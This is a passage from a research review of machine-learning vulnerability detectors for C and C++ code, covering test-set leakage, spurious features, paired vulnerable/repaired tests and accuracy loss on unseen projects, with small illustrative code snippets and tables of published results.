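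*Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured how much leakage could raise scores in the worst case. It fine-tuned CodeT5+, a successor to CodeT5, on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, each time adding part of the test set to the training data. With 20% of the test set added, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost linearly as more was added. The recall formula predicts much the same pattern. But these models were trained on the test functions with their labels, up to ten times each, whereas old versions of functions in pretraining data usually have no labels.

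The same paper tested whether seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had memorised PrimeVul. Each model was given the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions, along with the project's name and the commit's identifier, and had to supply the second half. No model reproduced any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. This is evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model could still have learned which function a famous CVE was in without being able to reproduce its code.

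Direct searches have found little overlap between test sets and pretraining data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found seven of Devign's roughly 2,730 test functions (0.3%) in pretraining data, and an average overlap of 0.7% across C and C++ benchmarks. This may be because code collections tend to hold the current version of a project, whereas vulnerability datasets consist largely of old versions.

Another approach is to compare results on flaws published before and after a model's training cutoff. If memory were inflating the scores, they should be lower on the newer flaws. Szolnoki and Antal found slightly higher scores on CVEs from after the cutoff for three of the four strongest commercial models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 was 0.480 on these CVEs and 0.444 overall. They write that all four models improved, but in their results DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.302 to 0.286. The test used just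 200 methods, and only about 80 of them would be new to Claude Sonnet 4, so differences this small are weak evidence.

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested eight models on flawed and repaired code from the Linux kernel. Average accuracy was 44.3% for CVEs up to 2024 and 44.7% for those from 2025, with refusals to decide counted as errors. The best model got 52.1% overall, where guessing would get 50%. These results give no sign of memorisation, but models that perform at chance have no inflated scores that could fall on newer CVEs.

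Counting shared CVE numbers can greatly overstate leakage between training and test data. The same study fine-tuned three models on existing datasets, some of which covered the same CVEs as the test. In 84% of these apparently contaminated cases, the training data contained nothing useful to memorise, because the vulnerable function was missing or was listed under a different CVE.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a high score can hold up on new flaws. It tested language-model agents that filter out a static analyser's false alarms. Three models that saw only the file names from a public benchmark guessed the labels with 50% to 52% accuracy, so they hadn't memorised the label for each file name. One agent also reached an F1 of 95.5% on flaws from five C and C++ projects. These flaws were fixed 10 to 12 months after its model's cutoff, so memory of the fixes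 can't explain the result, though five projects is a small sample.

Testing a model on CVEs published after its training cutoff doesn't guarantee that the code is new to it. More than two-thirds of the Linux flaws that Tran and colleagues studied had been in the kernel for over a year before anyone fixed them, so a model may have trained on the flawed function before its CVE existed, though without the report that identifies the flaw. Later models may also train on the reports, so Ouchebara and Dupont add newly published CVEs to VulSpot every month.

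## Features that predict the label without showing the flaw

Even if no copy of a test function is in the training data, a model may guess the label from something other than the flaw. This invented function copies a file name out of an archive:

```c
int pkz_copy_name(pkz_entry *e, char *out) {
    memcpy(out, e->name, e->name_len);
    return PKZ_OK;
}
```

Nothing checks that the name fits into `out`, so a long name can overwrite the memory after it. Suppose the training data contain 50 other functions from this project, and 45 are labeled vulnerable because they come from one large fixing commit. A model can then learn to associate the `pkz_` prefix with the vulnerable label and flag this function with 90% confidence while ignoring the `memcpy` line. It would flag the repaired version just as confidently, and the prefix would not help it find vulnerabilities in a project that uses different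 names.

The prefix is a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in one dataset without being part of the flaw. Devign has a milder example in names typical of one project. Chiu (2026), in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, reports that 51.0% of Devign's FFmpeg functions and 42.6% of its QEMU functions are labeled vulnerable. A name typical of FFmpeg therefore raises the odds of a vulnerable label by about 40% compared with one typical of QEMU. Other datasets contain words that directly reveal the label. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, had to replace words in the VulDeePecker dataset because, for example, a comment above a vulnerable function contained the word "bad".

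### Spurious features and weak risk signals

A function's length isn't part of a flaw either, but longer functions have more places for mistakes, so length probably goes with vulnerability in most projects. That makes it a weak risk signal. For any feature,

odds(vulnerable | feature) = odds(vulnerable) × P(feature | vulnerable) / P(feature | not vulnerable)

The last ratio stays above 1 in new code for a real risk signal, because it reflects how people write software, whereas the ratio for `pkz_` is high only because of how somebody assembled the dataset.

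A function's length can help predict the label in one setting and mislead in another. Repairs usually add code, such as a missing check. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of 1,000 pairs. Someone who always labeled the shorter version vulnerable would be right that often without reading any code. Among unrelated functions, longer ones are probably more likely to be vulnerable.

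### What word counts can achieve

Risse and colleagues tested how well a model can predict the label without seeing the code's structure. They trained a gradient boosting classifier only on the number of times each word appears in a function. This kind of classifier adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 with the best published results they found. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the shares of vulnerable functions they report.

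| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published model | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Word counts were enough for an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, even though they can't show whether a check comes before or after a memory access, or which variable it tests.

On Devign, accuracy is more informative than F1, because flagging every function as vulnerable gets a higher F1 than the word-count model does. Always answering "non-vulnerable" would be about 52% accurate, while the word-count model reached 63.2% and the best published model 67.6%. Word counts therefore account for roughly 11 of the 16 points that the best model gains over this baseline.

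The gap on DiverseVul is probably smaller than it looks. The 0.48 appears to be CodeT5 Small's score in Chen and colleagues' experiment with class weights, which used test data from six datasets. On DiverseVul alone, Zhang and Chen measured 0.32 for CodeT5. Word counts still score far below that, and Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may contain fewer features of this kind.

The experiment shows that a model can score highly on BigVul without analysing the code. It doesn't show that the published models do so, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove this, although they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the good scores. Also, not every useful word is spurious. A function that calls `memcpy` five times may really be riskier than one that never does, and the experiment doesn't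 separate words like `memcpy` from project names.

### Changing the code without changing what it does

A more direct way to test what a model relies on is to change a function's text without changing its behaviour. Renaming `pkz_copy_name` to `f1` leaves the flaw in place, so a model that detects the flaw should make the same prediction.

Risse and Böhme applied 11 such changes to Devign's test functions. The last was a random choice among the other ten. They tested six fine-tuned token models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

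| Change | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Adding white space | under 1 on average |
| Renaming the function or its parameters, or removing comments | about 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Adding code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Defining an extra function and calling it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

Averaged over all the changes, accuracy fell by 2.5 points from 65.7%. Always answering "non-vulnerable" is right for 54% of Devign's functions, so the models lost about a fifth of their advantage over that answer. Some of the loss may be due to input limits rather than spurious features, since inserted text can push the original code past a model's limit. But reordering parameters adds no text, and it still lowered one model's accuracy by more than ten points.

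Training on altered code can reduce or increase the accuracy lost on altered test code, depending on the changes used. When Risse and Böhme made the same change to the training and test functions, the models recovered 69% of the lost accuracy. When the two changes differed, the loss was 30% larger than with unaltered training code. Training on a random mixture of changes recovered part of the loss from a change outside the mixture. The models seem to have learned little more than to ignore the particular edits they trained on.

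Renaming had a much larger effect in Chiu's 2026 experiment. Chiu trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs in Devign, then replaced every name in the test functions with the same placeholder. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks vulnerable functions above others, fell from 0.638 to 0.527. A random order would score 0.456, so the classifier lost about three-fifths of its advantage over chance.

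This change was more drastic than Risse and Böhme's renaming. It turns the risky line in the example into `ID(ID, ID->ID, ID->ID)`, which hides the call to `memcpy` as well as the project's own names. The size of the effect is uncertain because the procedure must have altered more than the names. A second classifier's average precision also fell, from 0.638 to 0.550, even though it used only five measurements, such as the number of lines and parameters, which renaming should not change.

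Language-model agents are sensitive to rewritten code too. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used one agent to rewrite codebases in natural-looking ways, without telling it where the flaws were, and had other agents analyse the results. Their average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the rewritten code. Six simpler, artificial changes lowered it to 26.9% on average. Renaming variables was one of the two most damaging of these, partly because the new names could be confusing. An agent can counter the renaming by giving the variables sensible names before it starts its analysis.

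Spurious features alone don't explain the agents' losses. A name such as `buffer_size` describes what a variable is for, so a misleading name would slow down a human reviewer as well. The losses show that the agents depend on names, which is a weakness if an attacker chooses them, but this differs from treating a project's prefix as a sign of danger.

### Paired tests and the score from guessing

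Paired tests, in which a model has to flag a vulnerable function and clear its repaired version, are harder to pass with spurious features. The two versions usually share a project, author, topic and names, and a feature they share can't help the model tell them apart. A model that fails a pair flags both versions, clears both, or flags only the repaired one.

Guessing has a known score. If a model flags each function with probability p, whatever the code, then

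P(pair correct) = P(pair reversed) = p(1 − p)

If a model ignores the repair and flags each version of the code independently with probability p, it flags only the vulnerable version in p(1 − p) of pairs on average. This share is at most 25%, when p is one half, and it is zero for a model that flags everything. The model is equally likely to flag only the repaired version, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the share of pairs with that reversed result from the share with the correct result. The difference is zero on average for any model that ignores the repair, however often it flags code.

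The table gives percentage results for PrimeVul's pairs. The first seven rows come from the 2024 experiments by Ding and colleagues, and the rest come from Cichoń and Dmitruk. Rounding explains small mismatches.

| Model | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
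| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CodeGen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 11 | 6 |

The fine-tuned models labeled both versions as not vulnerable in 84% to 88% of pairs. Random guesses, made separately for each version and flagging functions as often as the models did, would have got 9% to 12% of pairs right. The models did worse because they almost always gave both versions the same answer, as one would expect if they relied on features the versions share.

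The newer models did only slightly better. Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 200 pairs from PrimeVul, so the share each model got correct has a margin of error of about five points either way. Most of the differences between models ranked next to each other could therefore be chance. They also tested 61 smaller open models on 1,000 pairs. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between the numbers of correct and reversed pairs was indistinguishable from zero.

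A model can have a high F1 score without being able to tell the two versions in a pair apart. Across six sets of pairs, the F1 of the seven models in the lower half of the table was strongly correlated with how often they flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and only weakly correlated with how many pairs they got right (0.16). GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, but got only 8% to 12% of pairs right.

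These models had only the text of one function and no tools, and stronger models have appeared since. Some of the pairs probably can't be decided without the surrounding program, and nobody has measured how well human experts do on them. A low score may therefore be due as much to the task as to the model.

Systems that split the work into several steps have done much better. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), agents that reason in three different ways debated each function and got 40% of PrimeVul's pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite Wang and Huang's result of 64%, from a system that first writes down how the code should behave. Guessing independently on each function would get at most 25%, so it can't explain either score.

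### Shortcuts inside the pairs

Training on pairs may not remove spurious features. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to score the vulnerable version in each pair above the repaired one. When the two versions were almost equally long, the probes typically ranked 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier using word frequencies. The activations therefore contain information that the models' answers don't reflect.

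Part of that information is that someone added code. When the repair in a pair removed code, the probes were right only about 55% of the time. A probe that detects an added check has learned something about repairs, and that knowledge is useful only if safe functions in general contain such checks.

Risse and Böhme built 13,100 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function from Devign and its repaired version. Six models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary Devign test but 43.4% on the pairs, where a model that ignored the repair would get 50%. CodeBERT got 29.4%, so it must have mistaken the repaired version for the vulnerable one in many pairs.

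If the models had learned that longer functions are riskier, repairs that add code would make them more likely to flag the repaired version. But a few extra lines seem unlikely to have such a large effect. Formatting differences are another possible explanation, because the vulnerable versions came from an existing copy of Devign, while Risse and Böhme extracted the repaired ones directly from the projects. When they trained the models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, accuracy on pairs rose to 59.8%, but accuracy on the ordinary test was only 55.9%.

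Larger language models show a similar pattern after fine-tuning. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five of them on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones. The models scored well on that kind of data, but they raised many false alarms on repaired code and got worse when edits to the code left its behaviour unchanged. Training on written reasoning reduced these problems but made the models miss more flaws. Huang and colleagues also report that the models' answers depend on how much of the text a repair changes, but the correlation is below 0.1, too weak to explain much.

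### When a correlated signal is good enough

A security team with time to read one function in ten needs a sensible reading order more than a verdict on each function. A feature can help set that order without being part of the flaw. *VulStyle* (Biringa, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding style is such a feature, since developers who leave return values unchecked or handle buffers inconsistently probably make dangerous mistakes more often. Its detector, also called VulStyle, takes each function's text and a list of the kinds of statements, expressions, types and declarations in it.

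VulStyle's F1 on BigVul is 95.1%, compared with 91% for LineVul and 89.1% for UniXcoder. Adding only style features to a text-only version raised its F1 from 47% to 61%, and adding the program's structure as well raised it to 95%. But the text-only version was unusually weak, since UniXcoder reached 89.1% without style features. VulStyle also has little or no advantage over UniXcoder on two other datasets. Its accuracy on Devign is 65.4%, against 65.2% for UniXcoder, and its F1 on DiverseVul is slightly lower.

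As with SPLVD, BigVul's wrong labels make the best result hard to interpret. VulStyle flagged 972 of the 1,026 test functions labeled vulnerable. If the same share of those labels is wrong as in Zhang and Chen's audit, at least 391 of the flagged functions are harmless.

Biringa and colleagues say that irregular style was strongly correlated with vulnerable code in BigVul. This may reflect careless programming or the particular projects and commits collected for BigVul. Comparing functions by the same developers in the same project would help separate these explanations.

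Chiu tested ranking directly, using word frequencies and the five simple measurements. On a random split of Devign, the top tenth of the list contained 16.1% of the vulnerable functions. About 73% of that tenth were vulnerable, compared with 46% overall, so a reviewer would have saved time by starting there. The five measurements alone did almost as well, at 15.6%. But when Chiu trained the classifier on FFmpeg and ranked QEMU's functions, the top tenth contained only 10.5% of the vulnerable ones, hardly better than a random order.

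A feature that correlates with the label is useful for ranking only if, in the code under review, functions that have it are vulnerable more often than functions that don't. A team can check this against past flaws in its own project if it has enough of them and trusts the labels. The team should also account for review time. If a function twice as long is twice as likely to be vulnerable but takes twice as long to review, reviewing long functions first finds no more flaws per hour.

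Automatic formatting and code written by language models make style more uniform, and Biringa and colleagues acknowledge that style is then of little use to a detector. Someone hiding a flaw in a contribution can also easily imitate the style of a careful developer. Biringa and colleagues have not yet tested VulStyle against automated attempts to disguise style.

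## Why accuracy falls on projects the model has not seen

A name prefix or coding style that helps a detector on one project may be missing from the next, or mean something different there. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for such differences between the training code and the code under review. Projects can differ in the code itself, in the share of functions that are vulnerable, and in what makes a function vulnerable. Each difference needs a different remedy, but most experiments change all three at once.

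### Different code, different base rates, different rules

These two invented lines make the same mistake. Both copy as many bytes as an incoming message asks for without checking that they fit:

```c
memcpy(dst, pkt->data, pkt->len);              // project A
buf_take(&out, frame_body(f), f->body_size);   // project B
```

A model trained on project A has seen `memcpy` many times but has never seen `buf_take`. If x is a function's text and y is its label, then P(x), the mix of functions the model sees, changes between project A and project B, while P(y | x), the chance that a function with a given text is vulnerable, stays the same. A model that had learned to compare lengths with buffer sizes would still be right in project B, but one that had learned to treat the word `memcpy` as a sign of a vulnerability would not.

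The base rate can also differ when the code looks alike. Take this line:

```c
strcpy(user->name, input);
```

Suppose that in both projects it is 20 times as common in vulnerable functions as in safe ones. If one function in ten is vulnerable, the odds for a function with this line are 20 × 1/9, which makes it 69% likely to be vulnerable. If one in 100 is vulnerable, the odds are 20 × 1/99 and the probability is 17%. When nothing but the base rate changes, from p to p′, a simple correction works:

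new odds = old odds × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The correction multiplies every function's odds by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and only the threshold has to move.

The hardest case is a different rule for what counts as a flaw:

```c
int load_entry(table *t, const char *key) {
    int i = parse_index(t, key);
    return t->items[i];
}
```

In project A, `parse_index` checks the number against the size of the table and returns 0 if it's out of range. In project B, it returns the number unchecked. The function that calls `parse_index` has identical code in both projects but is safe in A and vulnerable in B, so P(y | x) itself has changed. As with other context-dependent flaws, a function-level model has to be wrong in one of the two projects.

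The same conflict arises between datasets whose builders follow different labelling rules. Croft and colleagues accept a vulnerable label for a function that calls a flawed function, but Chen and colleagues reject it. A model that has learned one rule scores lower on data labelled under the other, even if it analyses the code perfectly.

### What happens to the scores

Chen and colleagues held out 95 randomly chosen projects and trained their 11 models on the remaining projects in the six merged datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the Devign model on FFmpeg and QEMU, then tested it on ReVeal, the dataset they had built from Chromium and Debian. Chiu trained the simple classifier described earlier on FFmpeg and tested it on QEMU. In *Addressing the C/C++ Vulnerability Datasets Limitation*, Curto, Giordano and Indelicato (2025) used CodeBERTa, a small transformer pretrained on code.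 They trained it on BigVul, DiverseVul and MegaVul (a newer collection from 992 projects), once with a random split and once with whole projects held out.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, except in the last row, which gives average precision in percent. The "no skill" column shows the F1 from flagging every function in the new projects or, in the last row, the average precision from ranking them at random. Both are calculated from the base rates, which for Chen's and Curto's tests have to be worked out from the published scores.

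| Model | New projects | Familiar projects | New projects' score | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95 projects from merged datasets | 37.9 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| Devign | Chromium and Debian | 57.2 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| CodeBERTa | Held out of BigVul | 83.4 | 79.9 | 12.2 |
| CodeBERTa | Held out of DiverseVul | 28.5 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| CodeBERTa | Held out of MegaVul | 49.8 | 25.2 | 14.8 |
| Word frequencies and code measurements | QEMU | 64.2 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

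In three of the six rows, the score on new projects is about what a detector with no skill would get, though a detector with such a score can still do better than chance. On DiverseVul, for example, CodeBERTa flagged 10.8% of the vulnerable functions and 4.0% of the others. Devign was close to guessing on Chromium and Debian, where it flagged 37% of the vulnerable functions and about 31% of the rest.

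Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, repeated the comparison five times on BigVul, holding out different projects each time. In each run, they trained on about 158,000 functions and tested on roughly 10,000 from familiar projects and 10,000 from new ones. F1 was 0.11 lower on new projects on average, and 0.32 lower in the worst case. LineVul's results varied a great deal between sets of held-out projects. Chen's and Curto's experiments each used a single selection of projects, so another selection might have given quite different numbers.

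BigVul is the exception in the table, with a loss of only 3.5 points. One explanation is that a feature can correlate with the label across all the projects in a dataset because the same people collected the data in the same way. A model can still use such a feature on held-out projects, but not on another dataset. The models that Ding and colleagues trained on BigVul scored 63% to 68% on BigVul but below 6% on PrimeVul.

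Unfamiliar types of flaw can lower a model's performance as much as unfamiliar projects can. Curto and colleagues also trained CodeBERTa on weakness types outside MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous and tested it on those 25. Its F1 on MegaVul was 25.1%, almost the same as its score on new projects. A new project probably contains some unfamiliar types of flaw, so these may cause part of the drop in performance on new projects.

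### How much of the fall comes from the base rate

Average precision, like F1, falls when vulnerable functions become rarer. Rearranging the precision formula gives the base rate behind a published result:

p / (1 − p) = precision / (1 − precision) × f / r

where r is recall and f the false positive rate. On the random split, CodeBERT had a precision of 39.25%, a recall of 36.54% and a false positive rate of 4.87%, so 7.9% of the functions were vulnerable. On the 95 new projects the figures were 13.34%, 10.80% and 2.65%, which gives 3.6%.

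The drop in the base rate explains less than half of the 26 points that CodeBERT's F1 lost. If CodeBERT had kept its recall and false positive rate while the base rate fell to 3.6%, its precision would have been 22% and its F1 27.5%, a loss of about 10 points. If we change the recall and false positive rate first and the base rate last, the base rate accounts for only about 3 points.

CodeBERT was worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones on the new projects, so a badly placed threshold isn't enough to explain the rest of the drop in accuracy. If reviewers had randomly discarded 46% of its alarms on the familiar projects, its false positive rate there would have fallen to 2.65%, the same as on the new projects, and its recall would have been 20%. Its actual recall on the new projects was about half that.

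The Devign result looks different, because most of the drop in F1 comes from the lower share of vulnerable functions in the unfamiliar projects. That share is 45% in the FFmpeg and QEMU data and 9.2% in the Chromium and Debian data. On familiar projects, the published scores imply a recall of 63% and a false positive rate of 44%, so Devign was already poor at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. If both rates stayed the same, the lower share alone would reduce F1 to 20.8%. That accounts for 36 of the 40 points lost, or 26 if the changes in recall and false positive rate are applied first.

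The best-known number from that experiment is a 73% average fall in F1, which Chakraborty and colleagues report for existing detectors applied to real-world projects. They measured the fall from the scores in the detectors' original papers. Those scores came from other datasets, which had different base rates and in some cases were more than 60% duplicates. The figure shows that the original scores poorly predicted performance on real projects, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing projects.

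In Chiu's test, the base rate falls from 45.6% to 42.6%, which can explain only about three of the 21 points lost. The classifier scored 19 points above a random ordering on the random split, but only one point above it on unseen projects. It also had less than half as many functions to train on in the unseen-project test, which may have contributed to the drop.

The effect can be much larger where flaws are very rare. Tran and colleagues tested models that predict which commits introduce a vulnerability, and found a mean average precision of 0.0235 over Linux and OpenSSL together and 0.0042 on Linux alone. They attribute the lower score on Linux to its more extreme class imbalance.

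### Thresholds that don't carry over

A detector can rank a new project's functions sensibly and still flag none of the vulnerable ones. *X-LocVul* (2026) tested UniXcoder on BigVul projects held out of training, using the threshold from the original data. Average precision was 0.472 in one setting, compared with 0.134 on the main test set, yet recall was near zero in most settings. The higher average precision may reflect a higher base rate of vulnerable functions, but together the results suggest that scores fell overall, leaving even the highest-ranked functions below the threshold.

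Curto's results may contain some of this too. Its reported area under the ROC curve fell on new projects, for example from 71% to 58% on MegaVul, and a change in the base rate can't cause that. But all its published areas equal (1 + r − f) / 2, the area under a curve drawn through a single threshold, so the fall could come from a worse ranking or a misplaced threshold.

Chiu recommends choosing the threshold on labelled functions from the new project. A team that only needs a list of functions to review can set the threshold without labels. If it has time to review 50 functions a week, it can choose a threshold that flags 50. Adjusting the threshold corrects for scores that shift up or down on the new project, but it doesn't change the order in which the detector ranks the functions.

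### A bound from domain adaptation theory

Domain adaptation is the study of how to use labels from one source of data, here project A, to do well on another, project B. Write ε_A(h) for the share of wrong answers that a detector h gives on A, and ε_B(h) for the share on B. A standard result in the field is

ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + d(A, B) + λ

The first term is the error on the project that supplied the labels, which ordinary training reduces.

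The second is the distance between the projects, d(A, B). Any two detectors of the kind being trained will disagree at some rate on A and at some rate on B, and d(A, B) is the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs of detectors. It is large if B contains a lot of code like `buf_take`, on which detectors that agree throughout A may give opposite answers. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, so unlabelled code is enough to estimate the distance.

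The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single detector h* can achieve on the two projects:

λ = ε_A(h*) + ε_B(h*)

On B, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_B(h) is at most ε_B(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on B. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on A by at most d(A, B). On A, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_A(h) + ε_A(h*). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

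Unfamiliar code mainly increases the distance. A different base rate can also increase it by changing the mix of functions, while a different rule increases λ. Suppose projects A and B contain the same code, so the distance between them is zero, but 20% of the functions, like `load_entry`, are safe in A and vulnerable in B. Any detector must give the same answer for identical text, so its error rates on the two projects add up to at least 20%, and a detector that is perfect on A misclassifies a fifth of the functions in B.

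The bound is not very informative about detection when flaws are rare. With base rates of 7.9% and 3.6%, as in Chen's experiment, a detector that never flags anything has error rates that add up to only 11.5%, so λ can't be higher than that. Its error on the new projects is only 3.6%, even though it finds no vulnerabilities. The bound is more informative for samples with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, where that detector is wrong half the time.

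### Making projects look alike

Unlabelled code from the new project is easy to get, and adversarial alignment uses it to reduce the distance. One network turns each function into a vector. A second predicts from the vector whether the function is vulnerable, using labels from A, and a third guesses which project the function came from. The third network trains to guess well, while the first trains to minimise

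classification loss on A − β × loss of the project guesser

where β sets how much the alignment counts. The first network is rewarded for vectors that reveal the flaw but not the project. A name prefix found only in A becomes a liability, and the vectors for `memcpy` and `buf_take` may move closer together.

CD-VulD and CPVD use other alignment methods for vulnerability detection. CD-VulD builds its vectors from token sequences and learns a way of measuring distance that makes the two projects' vectors overlap more. CPVD builds its vectors from code property graphs, using a graph attention network that learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node. It then reduces the difference between the two projects' vectors.

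Alignment does not help with `load_entry`, because its text is the same in both projects and its vectors already match. The classifier gives B's copy the same answer as A's, with high confidence. Aligning other functions can make predictions worse if the evidence that separates safe code from vulnerable code is specific to a project. For example, a network trained to ignore which version of `parse_index` a project uses would lose that evidence.

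Different base rates also cause errors. If alignment succeeds completely, the vectors from A and B have the same distribution, so any classifier flags the same share of functions in both. Suppose 8% of A's functions are vulnerable and 2% of B's. A classifier that is perfect on A flags 8% of B, and at least three-quarters of those alarms are false. An alignment method therefore needs an estimate of the new project's base rate, which is hard to get without labels.

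Chiu's renaming test shows how little a crude form of alignment can achieve. Replacing every name in QEMU's functions with one placeholder removed an obvious difference between the projects, and average precision rose from 0.436 to 0.458. Chiu suggests that the renaming reduced the influence of project-specific names. But the version of the classifier that used only the five simple measurements gained more, from 0.434 to 0.461, so hiding the names can't fully explain the improvement. Even the improved ranking was only slightly better than a random order.

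### Training on more projects

A model trained on hundreds of projects should depend less on the coding habits of any one. Chen and colleagues compared training with and without DiverseVul, which adds 295 projects to the earlier datasets. F1 on 95 unseen projects rose for 10 of the 11 models. CodeBERT went from 6.2% to 11.9% and PolyCoder from 4.1% to 11.4%, while NatGen, the exception, fell from 9.7% to 9.3%. The average rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, passing the 7.0% that flagging everything would score.

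The same additional data had hardly helped the best models on the random split, so data that adds little on familiar projects can still help on new ones. But DiverseVul added more than 10,000 vulnerable functions as well as new projects, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

Steenhoek and colleagues trained six models on 76,000 functions from Chrome alone, and then on the same number from about 50 other projects. The varied data brought no benefit, and five of the six models had a higher median F1 after training only on Chrome. This is strange because Croft and colleagues found that most of the Chromium fixes they checked in BigVul were the wrong commits. A feature shared by all of BigVul's vulnerable entries could explain the result. Or some test functions may have come from Chrome, since Steenhoek and colleagues report only that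 they kept the test projects out of the varied training set.

Curto and colleagues conclude that merging datasets significantly improves generalisation, but their results only weakly support this. Training on all three datasets raised F1 on DiverseVul from 28.5% to 34.7% and hardly changed it on the other two. These tests used random splits, so the model had already seen the projects in training. On new projects, the merged model scored 26.2%, only slightly above the 25.2% of the model trained and tested on MegaVul alone. Those two tests also used different functions, so the scores are not directly comparable.

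How the model uses the data may matter more. Giving each project equal weight in training lowered F1 on new projects for all three models that Chen and colleagues tried, although it might be expected to help. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 11.9% to 7.2%, perhaps because, as on the random split, it trained repeatedly on the same few functions from small projects.

Class weights did better, raising CodeT5 Small's F1 on new projects from 9.4% to 17.2%, the best result in the study. Its recall rose from 7.2% to 17.5% and its false positive rate from 1.8% to 3.2%, so its precision also improved slightly. CodeBERT gained less and its precision fell, which suggests that it mainly flagged more functions. Even with class weights, about five of every six CodeT5 Small alarms were false, and it missed more than four-fifths of the flaws.

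### Recent language models on new code

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues report much better results in *Data and Context Matter*. They built their training set, VulGate, by cleaning and merging ten earlier datasets and adding newer functions. It has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, and most closely resemble a function with the opposite label. A version of UniXcoder with additional training on C and C++ reached an F1 of 89.1% on a test sample from PrimeVul. Safdar and colleagues describe this as a drop of only 4–6% on unfamiliar data, compared with 40–70% for earlier models.

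However, PrimeVul is one of the ten datasets in VulGate. The test functions were held out of training, but the model had trained on others from the same collection, so neither the projects nor the labelling rule was new to it. The score also depends on the share of test functions that are vulnerable. If half of them are, as in VulGate, the reported precision of 87.1% would drop to about 16% at PrimeVul's natural rate, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable.

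A second test used Linux functions from 2024 and 2025, of which 78 were vulnerable and 1,805 were not. The model's precision was 93.7% and its recall 64.1%, meaning it found 50 of the vulnerable functions and raised about three false alarms. That would be useful in practice, but Linux features heavily in the merged datasets, so the test measures performance on newer code from a familiar project. On synthetic functions, the same model's recall was 50% and CodeBERT's was 10%, compared with about 90% for both on VulGate's own test set.

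*Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) tested its fine-tuned model, secSemScan, on five vulnerable Linux functions whose CVEs were absent from the model's training data. The model flagged all five and named the correct weakness type each time, while the static analyser Semgrep found none. Naming the type is harder than flagging every function, so the model wasn't just flagging everything. These results are encouraging, but five successes out of five are compatible with a true detection rate below 50%. The test also included no safe functions, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

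### Labels from the project itself

Labels from the project under review address all three differences, because they reflect its own code, its own base rate and, most importantly, its own rules about which functions check their input. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained Devign on Chromium and Debian, its F1 there rose from 16.7% to 29.9%. Recall fell from 37% to 27%, but the false positive rate also fell, from about 31% to 5%. Steenhoek and colleagues conclude from their own results that a customised model is much better than an off-the-shelf one.

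Training a model on the project it will check isn't enough by itself. *PatchCon* (November 2026) trained and tested models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired Linux functions. CodeBERT got only 4.9% of the pairs right and flagged both versions in 87.5% of them, even though its training data included the project's names, style and libraries.

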